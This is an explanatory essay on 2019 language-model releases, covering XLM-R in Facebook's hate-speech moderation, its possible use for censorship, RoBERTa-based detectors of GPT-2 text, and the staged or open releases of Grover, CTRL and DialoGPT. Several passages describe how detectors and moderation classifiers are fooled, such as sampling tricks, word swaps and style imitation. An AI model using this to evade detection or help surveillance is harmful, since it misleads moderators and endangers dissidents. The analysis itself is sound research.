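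This works because the classifier uses the encoder's numbers instead of the words. If an English sentence and its Swahili translation produce similar numbers, a classifier that has learned to separate English sentences will mostly separate the Swahili ones too. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) give an example in Hindi in *Lost in Translation*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-rights organisation. A model that rarely finds the Hindi words for "cold" and "shawl" together can still connect them if it finds each near its English equivalent and the two English words near each other. They add that researchers understand little about why this works as well as it does. Borrowed words, numbers and web addresses that appear in many languages seem to help.

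Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on XNLI's English examples and tested it in all 15 languages. Each question had three possible answers, including "neither", so random guessing would get a third right. The last column below shows the results when they added machine translations of the training examples.

| Language | Text for XLM-R (GiB) | mBERT, English examples (%) | XLM-R, English examples (%) | XLM-R, translated examples too (%) |
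|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300.8 | 82.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| German | 66.6 | 71.1 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Russian | 278.0 | 69.0 | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| Arabic | 28.0 | 64.9 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| Hindi | 20.2 | 60.0 | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 58.0 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 50.4 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| Average of all 15 | | 66.3 | 80.9 | 83.6 |

In Swahili, mBERT got about half the answers right, and XLM-R got almost three quarters. The alternative, translating every test question into English and giving it to RoBERTa, scored 66.7% in Swahili and 77.8% on average across languages.

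XLM-R still made 2.4 times as many mistakes in Swahili as in English. More training text does not fully solve the problem, since XLM-R did worse in Russian than in German despite having four times as much Russian text. The researchers also used some labelled examples in the other languages to choose between versions of the model, so the test did not rely entirely on English examples.

Transfer is also weaker on some tasks than on others. When tested on finding the names of people, places and organisations in German text, XLM-R scored 71.4 out of 100 after training on English examples and 85.8 after training on German ones. This gap appeared even though German is one of the languages with the most text on the internet, which is a good reason for developers to use examples in the target language when they have them.

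### An unfinished model, released at once

Facebook announced XLM-R on 7 November 2019, according to the date on an archived copy of Facebook AI's *XLM-R* (2019). It released the code and models through fairseq, PyText and XLM, three of its software collections. The researchers had promised in their paper to release the data too, but Facebook didn't mention the data in the announcement.

When Facebook first released XLM-R's weights, PyText's *XLM-RoBERTa* page offered base and large models for download, with a note that both were "still under training" and that Facebook would replace them later. The page for a later version of the release, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale (XLM-RoBERTa)*, lists two larger models, XL and XXL, released in June 2021. Facebook thus published its multilingual encoders in increasing sizes, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but it apparently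 released each when it became available rather than staggering them to study the risks.

In the announcement, Facebook said people posted on its platform in more than 160 languages. It named better detection of hate speech as a possible use, and said a single multilingual model would make it easier to launch products in several languages at once. It also hoped the release would help other researchers, particularly those working on languages with little data. Conneau and colleagues named the same benefit in their paper.

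"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale", the paper that introduced XLM-R, names no way to misuse the model, and Facebook did not name one either. The limitations the paper discusses are technical, such as the curse of multilinguality. GPT-2 appears in the appendix, in a table comparing model sizes.

### Facebook puts it to work

Facebook was already using XLM, the older model, to moderate posts. Six days after announcing XLM-R, it said in Facebook AI's *Community Standards report* (2019) that its software looked for hate speech in 40 languages. The company had acted against 7 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2019, up from 4.1 million in the first.

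In May 2020 the company was still working towards using XLM-R, at first to help human reviewers, according to Meta AI's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020). Its engineers liked having one classifier to maintain instead of one per language. They also acknowledged that a wrong decision can stop people from expressing themselves. A reply that quotes a slur to condemn it, for example, looks much like the original abuse.

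By November, XLM-R was helping to classify hate speech in multiple languages on Facebook and Instagram. Meta AI's *How AI is getting better at detecting hate speech* (2020) stated that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, software had found 94.7% before anyone reported it, up from 80.5% a year earlier and 24% in 2017. Schroepfer's *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection* (2021) put the figure at 97% for the last three months of 2020.

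XLM-R cannot account for most of this improvement, because the rate had already reached 88.8% in the first quarter of 2020, before the company reported using the model. Facebook introduced other systems in the same period, including one that selected better training examples and one that made large models more efficient to run. The company did not publish a figure for XLM-R's contribution.

The rate is also easy to misunderstand. Suppose people post 100 hateful messages, software finds nine, and a user reports a tenth. If Facebook removes those ten, its software has found 90% of the hate speech Facebook removed, but 90 of the 100 messages are still online. The rate also leaves out harmless posts that Facebook removed by mistake.

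Documents leaked in 2021 suggested that the software missed a great deal of hate speech. According to Citi Newsroom's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, an internal estimate from that March found that automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3 to 5% of all views of hate speech. Schroepfer's 97% can also be true, because it is a share of what Facebook removed, while the estimate is a share of all the hate speech people saw.

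Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied that it was "not true" that the company misrepresented its progress, according to Gizmodo Australia. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) argued that the best measure is how much hate speech people see. He put this at about five views in every 10,000, down by almost half from three quarters earlier. Facebook could lower that number by showing suspect posts to fewer people, without deleting any.

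Rosen is right that views matter more than removals, but an overall average can fall while the problem gets worse in a language with few speakers. The company did not break down its results by language in its posts about XLM and XLM-R. Wired's *Facebook Says Its New AI Can Identify More Problems Faster* (2021) described leaked discussions in which employees worried that moderation software was inadequate for the languages of Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that they lacked the data to adapt it to different Arabic dialects.

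XLM-R's training data makes those worries plausible. It included 0.8GiB of Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopian government, and 0.1GiB of Oromo, which tens of millions of Ethiopians speak. It had no Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, where a civil war began in November 2020.

### Why a good classifier flags so many innocent posts

Hate speech is so rare that many of the posts flagged by even an accurate classifier are not hateful. If Rosen's figure of five in 10,000 applies to posts as well as views, a classifier that catches all five hateful posts and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest will flag about 100 posts that are not hateful. Fewer than one in twenty of its flags will be correct.

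Facebook dealt with this partly by leaving the hard cases to people. Its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) explains that AI often acted on straightforward cases and ranked the more complicated ones for reviewers. A company can also set software to delete only the posts it rates most likely to be hateful, which removes fewer innocent posts but misses more hateful ones.

However, reviewers have to understand what they read. In a survey for *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, English speakers who read translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers who read the originals. A classifier trained on such reviewers' decisions will also reproduce their misunderstandings.

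### CDT's objections

Nicholas and Bhatia doubted that multilingual models could moderate speech fairly across languages. They gave the example of Assamese, which about 15 million people speak, mostly in north-east India. The phrase "Bangladeshi Muslim" is neutral in many places, but in Assam it can be a coded insult because it presents local Muslims as foreigners. A model that applies patterns learned from other languages would probably miss the insult.

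The example of Assamese is even stronger when applied to XLM-R. The model trained on about 5 million tokens of Assamese, compared with 55.6 billion of English, and Assamese is one of the languages with less training data than the minimum its creators recommended. To use XLM-R to judge speech in Assamese, a developer would need local examples and people who know the local politics to label them.

Another of their objections concerns machine translation. The Basque word for "dove" can be an insult, which a model might miss if it learned the word from translated English, where doves suggest peace. The objection applies less directly to XLM-R, whose creators chose to pretrain it on web pages in each language rather than on paired translations. But many web pages are machine translations, and XLM-R got its best XNLI scores with translated training examples.

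Mistakes are also hard to trace. Google researchers found that their classifier labelled the Italian word *sfiga*, roughly "bad luck", as hateful because two of the three training examples containing those letters had been insults. Nicholas and Bhatia argued that in a multilingual model such an error could spread to a Turkish word with the same meaning, and that an engineer who knew no Italian would struggle to find the cause.

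They also wrote that in some languages multilingual models detect hate speech no better than random guessing, but they did not say that this result came from XLM-R, so it should not count as a measurement of that model. They attributed to Meta the claim that XLM-R could detect harmful content in all 100 of its languages. The post they cited, Meta AI's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), does not mention XLM-R and makes a claim about more than 100 languages for a different system, Few-Shot Learner. This mistake does not undermine their general criticism, but Meta had not promised as much for XLM-R as they thought.

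Anyone can test the published XLM-R, but outsiders cannot use it to check how Facebook moderates, because Facebook's classifiers also depend on its private labels, its other software and its thresholds for deleting a post. Nicholas and Bhatia pointed out that the models companies publish for research differ from the ones they use in their products. They wanted companies to disclose which languages they use such models in, and to let people appeal to human reviewers who know the language.

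Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to their report. Meta (2022) had earlier argued for openness, saying that harmful content was a problem for the whole industry and that it shared tools such as XLM-R so that others could improve them. Such tools could certainly help a small platform or a university. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), many researchers in the Global South had built datasets for their own languages and dialects, sometimes with students and friends labelling the examples, but often felt that technology companies ignored them. Open weights help these researchers build a classifier, though Facebook may still choose not to use it.

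### The same tool for a censor

A programmer who can fine-tune XLM-R to find hate speech can also fine-tune it to find criticism of a government by changing only the labels. The classifier can catch some paraphrases that a list of banned words would miss. A censor who accepts more mistakes in languages without labels can also cover ten languages without needing readers of all ten to label thousands of posts.

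XLM-R's languages include Uyghur, Kurdish and Burmese. XNLI covers none of them, so XNLI results do not show how well the model would work in those languages. It might work badly in Uyghur and Kurdish, because its training data included only about 0.4GiB of each.

Meta's Few-Shot Learner needed few or no labelled examples of a new offence. Meta's engineers turned the rule into a sentence, such as "This is hate speech", and had the model judge whether a post implied it, which is essentially the same task as in XNLI. Meta said that with this system it could start enforcing a rule within weeks instead of months. It had tried the system on posts that discouraged vaccination with questions like "Vaccine or DNA changer?".

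Meta had also trained that system on years of labelled posts, which outsiders do not have. But a programmer could fine-tune the public XLM-R on XNLI and test posts against a sentence such as "This person supports the strike". The results would be cruder, though perhaps good enough for someone who only wants a list of people to investigate. A platform that deletes 100 innocent posts to catch five may lose users, but a secret police force can tolerate that many errors because the harm falls on the people it wrongly investigates.

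Nicholas and Bhatia noted that misspellings, changed spacing or an added friendly word like "love" can fool these classifiers. Such tricks make moderation harder, but they can also give dissidents some protection.

Companies are known to use multilingual models to judge what people write. Nicholas and Bhatia name not only Meta but also Alphabet, whose Perspective API scores comments in 18 languages, and the dating app Bumble, which looks for abusive messages in at least 15. The government censorship described above is a possibility inferred from how XLM-R works, not a documented case. As with GPT-2, the open release would probably matter less to a large state than to a smaller government or a private surveillance company, for which obtaining the 500 processors and 2.5TB of cleaned text used in training would be a serious obstacle.

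Nicholas and Bhatia also worried about governments using language models to decide who gets benefits or refugee status, and urged governments not to make such decisions without oversight. They warned against laws that require, even inadvertently, platforms to moderate with these models. A short legal deadline for removing forbidden posts could in effect require automated censorship, because a large platform might be unable to meet it with human reviewers alone.

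## The GPT-2 detector built on RoBERTa

When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, it also published a detector it had made by fine-tuning RoBERTa. Facebook had put RoBERTa's weights online about three months earlier, so OpenAI did not have to pretrain its own encoder.

### How OpenAI built and tested it

OpenAI fine-tuned both sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 and 355 million weights, to distinguish human text from text generated by GPT-2. The human examples came from WebText, GPT-2's training data. Solaiman and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 texts of each kind that they had kept out of the training. Every text was 510 tokens long, or roughly 360 English words. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing.

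The detector was less accurate on short texts. Accuracy reached about 90% at 100 tokens (around 70 words), and many product reviews and social media posts are shorter than that. Training on texts of random length instead of a fixed length improved accuracy most on short texts.

The detector that OpenAI had released in May was much simpler. It counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words, gave more weight to those that were rare across the whole collection of texts, and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to classify each text from the weighted counts. It was right 74% to 93% of the time on text from the largest GPT-2 model and 88% to 97% of the time on text from the smallest, depending on how OpenAI had sampled the text.

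OpenAI also tried a method that needed no training. It used GPT-2 to compute the probability of a text and classified the text as machine-written if the probability was above a cut-off, since GPT-2 tends to assign a higher probability to its own output than to human writing. This method was 83% to 85% accurate on text for which a method based on counting words was at least 93% accurate. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but still used the original model to compute the probabilities, accuracy dropped to 76%.

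### The effect of sampling

The person running GPT-2 chooses how to draw tokens from the probabilities it computes. Plain sampling draws from the whole vocabulary in proportion to the probabilities. Top-40 sampling draws only from the 40 most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 90%, so the set is smaller when the next token is easier to predict.

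This choice greatly affects a detector's accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of three detectors, all built on the larger RoBERTa, on text from the largest GPT-2. The first was trained on text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and the other two on text from the largest.

| Machine text used in training | Tested on plain samples | Tested on top-40 samples | Tested on nucleus samples |
|---|---|---|---|
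| Plain samples | 96.7% | 66.2% | 75.6% |
| Top-40 samples | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus samples | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on top-40 samples was almost perfect on other top-40 samples but no better than guessing on plain samples. Since half the test texts were written by humans, it probably labelled nearly every text in the plain-sample test as human. This is likely because people regularly use words to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability, while top-40 sampling never does. A detector could learn to treat such words as a sign of human writing, but plain sampling produces them too.

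Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, the paper on Grover, put this in mathematical form for nucleus sampling. If the shortlist covers a share p of the probability, every token of a machine-written text comes from the shortlist. A human text of n tokens stays inside it throughout with a probability of about

pⁿ

With p = 0.96 and n = 100, this is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or just under 2%. With 500 tokens it is about one in a billion. These numbers are idealised because the formula assumes human writing is drawn from the model's own probabilities, but they help explain why longer texts are easier to classify. A detector must still infer where the shortlist ended, and it may get the boundary wrong.

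Detection accuracy also depends on the size of the generator. A detector trained on plain samples from the smallest GPT-2 was right 99.2% of the time on that model's text and 85.0% on the largest model's. A detector trained on the largest model's text also worked well on the smallest model's, but defenders may only have examples from a weaker model than the one the attacker uses.

OpenAI trained its published detector on a mixture of plain and nucleus samples, which should help it cope with other sampling methods, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*. OpenAI offered both sizes for download, with a web page for trying them out and a script for training new detectors. Hugging Face lists the smaller one under the MIT licence, the same as RoBERTa. OpenAI acknowledged that the detector was dual-use, because publishing it could help people evade detection as well as study it.

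### Is a generator its own best detector?

Zellers and colleagues had concluded in May 2019 that the best defence against Grover was Grover. They gave each detector 5,000 genuine news articles and 5,000 that Grover had written, then tested it on 8,000 more. The largest Grover, with 1.5 billion weights, detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best detector built on another model managed 73%. That comparison favours Grover, because the other detectors were much smaller. Detectors of similar size were closer together:

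| Detector, with about 350 million weights | On articles by the 355-million Grover | On articles by the 1.5-billion Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| BERT | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 | 77.2% | 70.1% |

This surprised the researchers because BERT usually does better on reading tests than a left-to-right model. They suggested that a detector needs to model language much as the generator does, and that a left-to-right model can more easily detect where the generator excluded unlikely words.

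Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa and a GPT-2 of equal size to detect GPT-2's text, and RoBERTa was consistently more accurate. They called this "in part contrary" to the Grover result. They suggested that using the context on both sides of a word makes a model better at detection, even though it makes the model less useful for writing.

Two details help reconcile the findings. Zellers and colleagues tested BERT, a weaker encoder than RoBERTa, because RoBERTa did not exist yet. Their Grover detector also had an unusual advantage because it started with almost the same weights as the generator and had trained on the same news articles. It was built from a copy of Grover saved after 700,000 training steps, and the generator was the same model after 800,000 steps.

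In their table, GPT-2 did about as well as BERT, even though it has Grover's network design and also reads from left to right. It was pretrained on different text from Grover, which suggests to me that Grover's lead came more from its similarity to the generator and exposure to the same training data than from its reading direction.

RoBERTa had much in common with GPT-2. Its pretraining text included OpenWebText, the students' imitation of WebText, and it splits text into tokens with GPT-2's scheme. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the two models have different tokenisers, which seems to be a mistake. Some of the human-written pages in OpenAI's test may also have been in RoBERTa's training data. OpenAI compared RoBERTa with a GPT-2 model of about RoBERTa's size, so it remains open whether the full GPT-2, with four times as many weights, would have been better at detecting its own output.

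Grover's creators based their case for releasing strong generators on the Grover result, and OpenAI's result weakens that case. From July 2019, anyone could train a reasonable detector using Facebook's encoder and the sample texts that OpenAI had published in May, without the largest GPT-2's weights.

Other companies, including Salesforce, also fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect machine-written text. Salesforce used 250,000 human-written documents and 250,000 machine-written ones. Its detector's detection rate also fell as texts got shorter, but a detector trained on GPT-2's output worked fairly well on text from CTRL, Salesforce's own generator.

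### Facebook's experiment

Facebook AI was working on detection before it released RoBERTa. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake?*, published their study in June.

The researchers took 160-token passages from novels, news articles and Wikipedia. They kept 120 or 140 tokens of each and had a text generator replace the other 40 or 20, which were always at the beginning or the end. They did this ten times per passage, producing ten partly fake versions. The detector scored these and the genuine passage, and it succeeded if the genuine one scored highest.

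In training, the researchers used the penalty

max(0, 1 − score of the genuine text + score of the fake)

The penalty is zero once the genuine text scores at least one point higher than the fake. The researchers applied it to the highest-scoring fake because this worked better than averaging over several fakes.

The best detector picked out the genuine version 93.8% of the time on novels, 86.7% on news and 75.0% on Wikipedia. Guessing among the eleven texts would succeed 9% of the time. The 93.8% is not comparable to OpenAI's 95%. Facebook's detector had to pick the genuine text over ten fakes at once, which is hard, but the task was made easier because exactly one of the eleven was always genuine and they all shared the same context. A moderator usually has a single post and no such guarantee. Similar help raised the largest Grover's accuracy on its own articles from 91.6%, when they came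 singly, to 98.8%, when it had to choose between a genuine and a fake article with the same headline.

The detector did badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In this table the generator was always trained on the same kind of text as the test passages.

| Detector trained on | Novels | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 93.8% | 41.7% | 26.2% |
| News | 47.5% | 86.7% | 36.3% |
| Wikipedia | 51.2% | 54.9% | 75.0% |
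| All three | 91.0% | 86.6% | 74.1% |

Training the detector on all three kinds of text almost solved the problem when the tests used those same kinds. Even on a familiar kind of text, a much larger generator cut the news result from 86.7% to 51.4%. When the researchers had the second-smallest GPT-2 continue the news passages, the detector succeeded only 44.2% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues thought the detector had learned to recognize text from the generator used in its training, not human writing. It scored blocks of random words higher than real text. The researchers also raised a fake passage's score above the genuine one's by replacing five words, although the new version contained the phrase "After Health with a degree in edited", which no human reader would accept.

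Their results give Grover's creators some support. On all three kinds of text, a left-to-right detector beat one built on BERT, by 93.6% to 89.7% on novels. But the left-to-right detector had 203 million weights and the BERT detector had 125 million, so size may account for some of the difference.

Facebook had to build text generators to produce the fakes. The main one, TransfBig, had 203 million weights, between the sizes of the two smallest GPT-2 models. Solaiman and colleagues described it as similar to GPT-2. Facebook's researchers trained separate versions on novels, news and Wikipedia. They also built TransfHuge, the bigger generator in the news test, which had 1.4 billion weights and was trained on about 16 billion words of news.

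In June 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its two largest models, Facebook had a news generator almost as big as the full GPT-2. The designs of the smaller generators were in fairseq, Facebook's public software library, but the paper does not offer trained weights for any of the generators, and Facebook does not appear to have published them. The generators were built only to test detectors, and researchers often don't publish such models. The paper does not give caution as a reason, although the contrast with RoBERTa, which Facebook released freely a month later, might suggest it.

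### What 95% accuracy means on a website

As with hate speech, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when the target is rare. Suppose a website receives a million posts and 1% of them are machine-written. If its detector is wrong 5% of the time on each kind, it flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. Only about 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written.

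In general, if b is the share of posts that are machine-written and e is the error rate, the share of flags that are correct is

b(1 − e) / [b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e]

| Error rate | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

The last two rows correspond to the accuracy that OpenAI had asked for in August 2019, 99.9% to 99.99%. To go from 95% to 99.9%, the detector has to cut its error rate from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50.

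The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common machine-written text is. If machines wrote half the posts, 95% of the flags from a detector with a 5% error rate would be correct.

A moderator can also judge accounts instead of single posts. With a 5% error rate, the detector will flag about one of 20 posts written by a person and about 19 of 20 written by a machine. That would make the two accounts very easy to tell apart if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because someone whose style resembles GPT-2's in one post is likely to write the next one in the same style.

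Solaiman and colleagues suggested that websites also look at how quickly an account produces text, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. These clues work equally well against people paid to write spam, and they remain useful when a better generator comes out. Human judgement was a weaker safeguard. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito and colleagues found that paid online workers did about as well as chance at spotting machine-written passages. University students who had first gone through examples together did much better.

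### Against the models of 2025 and 2026

RoBERTa-based detectors have since performed poorly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared an open-source detector based on RoBERTa with three commercial ones, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, on texts such as news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, along with machine versions from four recent models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the August version of the study that the RoBERTa detector wrongly labelled 30% to 69% of human texts as machine-written. Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research* later gave the range as 30% to 78%. Pangram missed at most 2% of any model's texts and had a false-alarm rate close to zero on medium and long passages.

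A detector that wrongly flags 30% of human-written posts is useless on most websites. In the example of a million posts, it would flag 297,000 human-written ones, so even if it caught every machine-written post, only about one flag in thirty would be correct.

It is odd that the detector failed in this direction. Bakhtin and colleagues' explanation would instead predict that an old detector mistakes new machine text for human writing, because that text does not resemble the output of the generator the detector was trained on. Perhaps résumés and short reviews differ so much from the human examples in its training data that its classifications of them mean very little.

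*DetectAnyLLM* (2025), a paper on a newer detection method, also reported that RoBERTa-based detectors scored far below Fast-DetectGPT, which classifies a text using the probabilities a language model assigns to its words. In 2019, OpenAI's crude version of that approach had performed worse than a simple detector based on word counts.

These results reflect the detectors' training more than RoBERTa's ability as an encoder. Fine-tuning the same weights on text from recent models would probably produce a much better detector, at least for those models. Nobody seems to have published a test of RoBERTa-based detectors on text from 2026 models, so we can only guess how badly the old ones would do now.

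The commercial detectors are doing better than OpenAI implied in 2019, when it expected detection to become harder as models grew. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on new machine-written passages and 495 human passages written before ChatGPT existed. The Decoder reported that the detectors missed at most 0.7% of the machine texts when the prompt was a few words long. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the human passages, and the other two flagged none.

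Zero mistakes in 495 passages is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, well above the 0.1% that OpenAI had asked for in 2019. The detectors also missed far more texts when the models imitated a particular author's style from writing samples.

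## How other text generators were released in 2019

Many developers of other text generators in 2019 were as cautious as OpenAI was with GPT-2, but not all were, so a model's ability to write does not fully explain why some models were withheld. The University of Washington, Hugging Face and a student in Munich each held back a large generator. But before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, Salesforce published a slightly bigger generator and Google published one about seven times as big.

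### Grover and the defenders

Grover is the closest match to GPT-2. Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI used GPT-2's architecture and trained versions with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters on news articles. They wanted to study machine-written fake news before it became common, and they credited OpenAI's staged release with drawing attention to the problem.

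Grover takes a website, date, author and headline and writes an article to fit them, whereas GPT-2 continues an opening. Grover can also supply whichever of these details is missing. In one example, an attacker provides the website, date and headline of an anti-vaccine story. Grover writes the article, invents an author, and then replaces the headline with a more realistic one. The researchers built in this control because they expected real propagandists to need it. It made Grover better suited to fake news than GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that Grover wrote believable news more reliably, but thought GPT-2's broader training might make GPT-2 easier to misuse in other ways.

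The Grover team paid workers to rate human-written articles and articles Grover wrote from the same headlines and dates. The workers rated Grover's news below human-written news, but they found its propaganda more trustworthy than articles from propaganda sites (2.42 against 2.19 out of 3). Grover's propaganda fitted its headlines slightly less well than the human-written propaganda did (2.64 against 2.85), so Grover may have lost some of the message while improving the style.

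By July 2019 the Grover team had published the code and the smaller models, but it gave the largest model, Grover-Mega, only to researchers who applied. More than 30 groups had received it by the time Rowan Zellers, first author of the Grover paper, defended the decision in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient.

Zellers thought Grover could do little damage yet. A news article runs to several paragraphs and draws on a lot of knowledge about the world, so readers and software have many chances to notice a mistake, and attackers would still need a lot of human labour to steer the model. He also doubted that a serious attacker would bother with Grover's weights, since training the largest version cost only $35,000 and such an attacker could afford a bigger model. But researchers needed the weights to study attacks, and a fine-tuned Grover was the best detector of Grover's own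 articles.

The price is plausible. Zellers and colleagues trained Grover-Mega for two weeks (336 hours) on 256 TPU cores, at $0.30 per core-hour:

256 × 336 × $0.30 ≈ $25,800

They spent another $10,000 collecting the articles, which probably explains the $35,000 figure. That is about a third of what Jeremy Howard had guessed it would cost to copy GPT-2, though still too much for most amateurs.

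The claim that defenders need the generator has mixed support, because OpenAI later detected GPT-2's text more accurately with RoBERTa than with a GPT-2 of equal size. Zellers and colleagues trained a detector mostly on articles by a smaller Grover, plus 16 to 256 articles by the largest one. The detector was right about 78% of the time, compared with 92% when all the machine-written examples came from the largest Grover. Examples from the strongest generator clearly help, but OpenAI had published such examples for GPT-2 without releasing the weights.

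This defense also has a drawback, because releasing a strong detector of disinformation means releasing a generator too. The project's website, *Grover* (2019), acknowledges that such detectors "will also be strong disinformation generators".

Zellers was unhappy with his own procedure because checking every applicant took time and his team had made up the rules without consulting anyone. He suggested that researchers could upload a risky model to a public repository, where others could study the code of a smaller version and reviewers could vote on whether to release the weights. A vote would involve more people in the decision, but reviewers of machine-learning papers have no special knowledge of how propagandists work.

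On 17 September the team dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega. It explained that several months had passed and others had released large language models, so it saw little harm in doing the same. Researchers still had to apply for RealNews, the articles used to train Grover. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 seven weeks later.

### Salesforce asks for a second opinion

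Salesforce, a business-software company, also released its generator, CTRL, in September. The model has 1.63 billion weights, and *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) described it as the largest language model yet released publicly.

A user steers CTRL with a code at the start of the text, such as "Reviews" followed by a star rating. The code can also be an invented web address. From a made-up CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, CTRL generated a story about Bush and Blair when the year in the address was 2007, and about Trump and May when it was 2018. The 2007 story included quotations attributed to Blair. A user could therefore get a fake CNN report for a chosen date by supplying only a web address, which is very close to what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2.

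Salesforce released every CTRL model it had trained. Keskar and colleagues cited openness and replicability as reasons, and argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had historically been inadequate for governing technologies with many uses. They asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release beforehand, and ran an exercise in which the team imagined how people might misuse CTRL. They concentrated on what was possible rather than probable, because formal risk assessment had a poor record of foreseeing the biggest effects of new inventions.

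Salesforce asked users not to promote or profit from violence, hate, environmental destruction, human-rights abuses or damage to people's health. It also gave them questions to consider and an email address for reporting what they were building. The researchers admitted their code of conduct had no legal force. Spammers were unlikely to report themselves, so Salesforce would mostly hear from well-meaning users, though the team also planned to watch for other uses itself.

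The outside review was the more serious safeguard because it came while Salesforce could still change its plans. Its quality is hard to judge because Keskar and colleagues' discussion of ethics describes the procedure but not the misuses they foresaw or what the experts advised. Still, none of this required Salesforce to withhold anything, and Facebook could easily have done something similar for BART a month later.

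### Microsoft withholds ten lines of code

In February 2019, OpenAI published a short program for generating text but withheld its larger models. In November, Microsoft instead released the weights and training code for a chatbot model, DialoGPT (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), but withheld the decoder, the code that chooses words using the model's probabilities.

Microsoft trained DialoGPT on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. It released two versions of the model at each of three sizes, with 117, 345 and 762 million weights. One version was trained from scratch, and the other started from the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI had already published in its staged release.

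The researchers said they could not release the decoder because of "occasional toxic outputs". They had removed training examples containing words from a long blocklist and left out many of Reddit's more offensive forums, but the model could still produce offensive replies. Invited users could try a demonstration with additional controls.

The decoder that Microsoft withheld from DialoGPT was the easiest part to replace. Microsoft's project page links to several that outsiders wrote, including a ten-line one from Hugging Face. By March 2020 anyone could chat with DialoGPT through Hugging Face's software, so withholding the decoder did almost nothing to hinder a malicious user.

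Microsoft released its dialogue model, DialoGPT, without a decoder. This precaution may have mattered especially to Microsoft because it had already had to take down Tay, its offensive Twitter chatbot. Zhang and colleagues left responsibility for the decoder with the user and said that inappropriate output did not reflect the company's views. They also said that a major motive for the release was to let researchers study such output and find ways to reduce it.

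The DialoGPT researchers' concerns differed from OpenAI's. Their paper's section on risks covers offensive language, bias, and the model's tendency to agree with unethical statements. It does not mention using DialoGPT to impersonate people, even though the researchers had measured how human it seemed. In one test, judges saw a real Reddit reply next to one from DialoGPT and decided which was more likely to be human. They chose DialoGPT's reply 50% of the time and the real one 46% of the time, and were undecided on the rest. DialoGPT had written 16 replies each time, and a second model had picked the one that best matched the question. The researchers thought the real replies did poorly because many were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges did not know. The test also covered only single replies, which are much easier to fake than a conversation.

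### Models that stayed private

According to OpenAI, Hugging Face released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 in May 2019, discussed the ethics of doing so, and decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, whose size OpenAI did not give. Hugging Face published information about the limitations of chatbots with the demonstration. It was evidently less cautious about Microsoft's chatbot, for which it later supplied the missing decoder.

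In August 2019 the start-up AI21 Labs announced a text generator called HAIM but released only a version with 345 million weights, which it noted was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21 was in effect using other laboratories' decisions as its safety limit. This rule is easy to follow, but the limit rises whenever somebody else publishes a bigger model, as OpenAI did that same month.

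NVIDIA had the largest generator of the summer. OpenAI reported in its August post that NVIDIA researchers had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as OpenAI's own. NVIDIA had put its code online but apparently not the weights, since a month later Salesforce could describe a model with 1.63 billion weights as the largest ever released. Without a stated reason, keeping the weights private is not evidence of caution, because NVIDIA may have worried about misuse or may have trained the model to show off its processors and seen no reason to give it away.

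The two student copies of GPT-2 make a cleaner comparison because both were attempts to reproduce the same model. The type of model therefore cannot explain why only one was published. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, wrote in June about replicating the 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it. Solaiman and colleagues report that he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He titled his explanation "The Hacker Learns to Trust". Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the Brown students who had built OpenWebText, published their copy in August, partly to show that replication was feasible.

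### Google's T5 and Facebook's own generators

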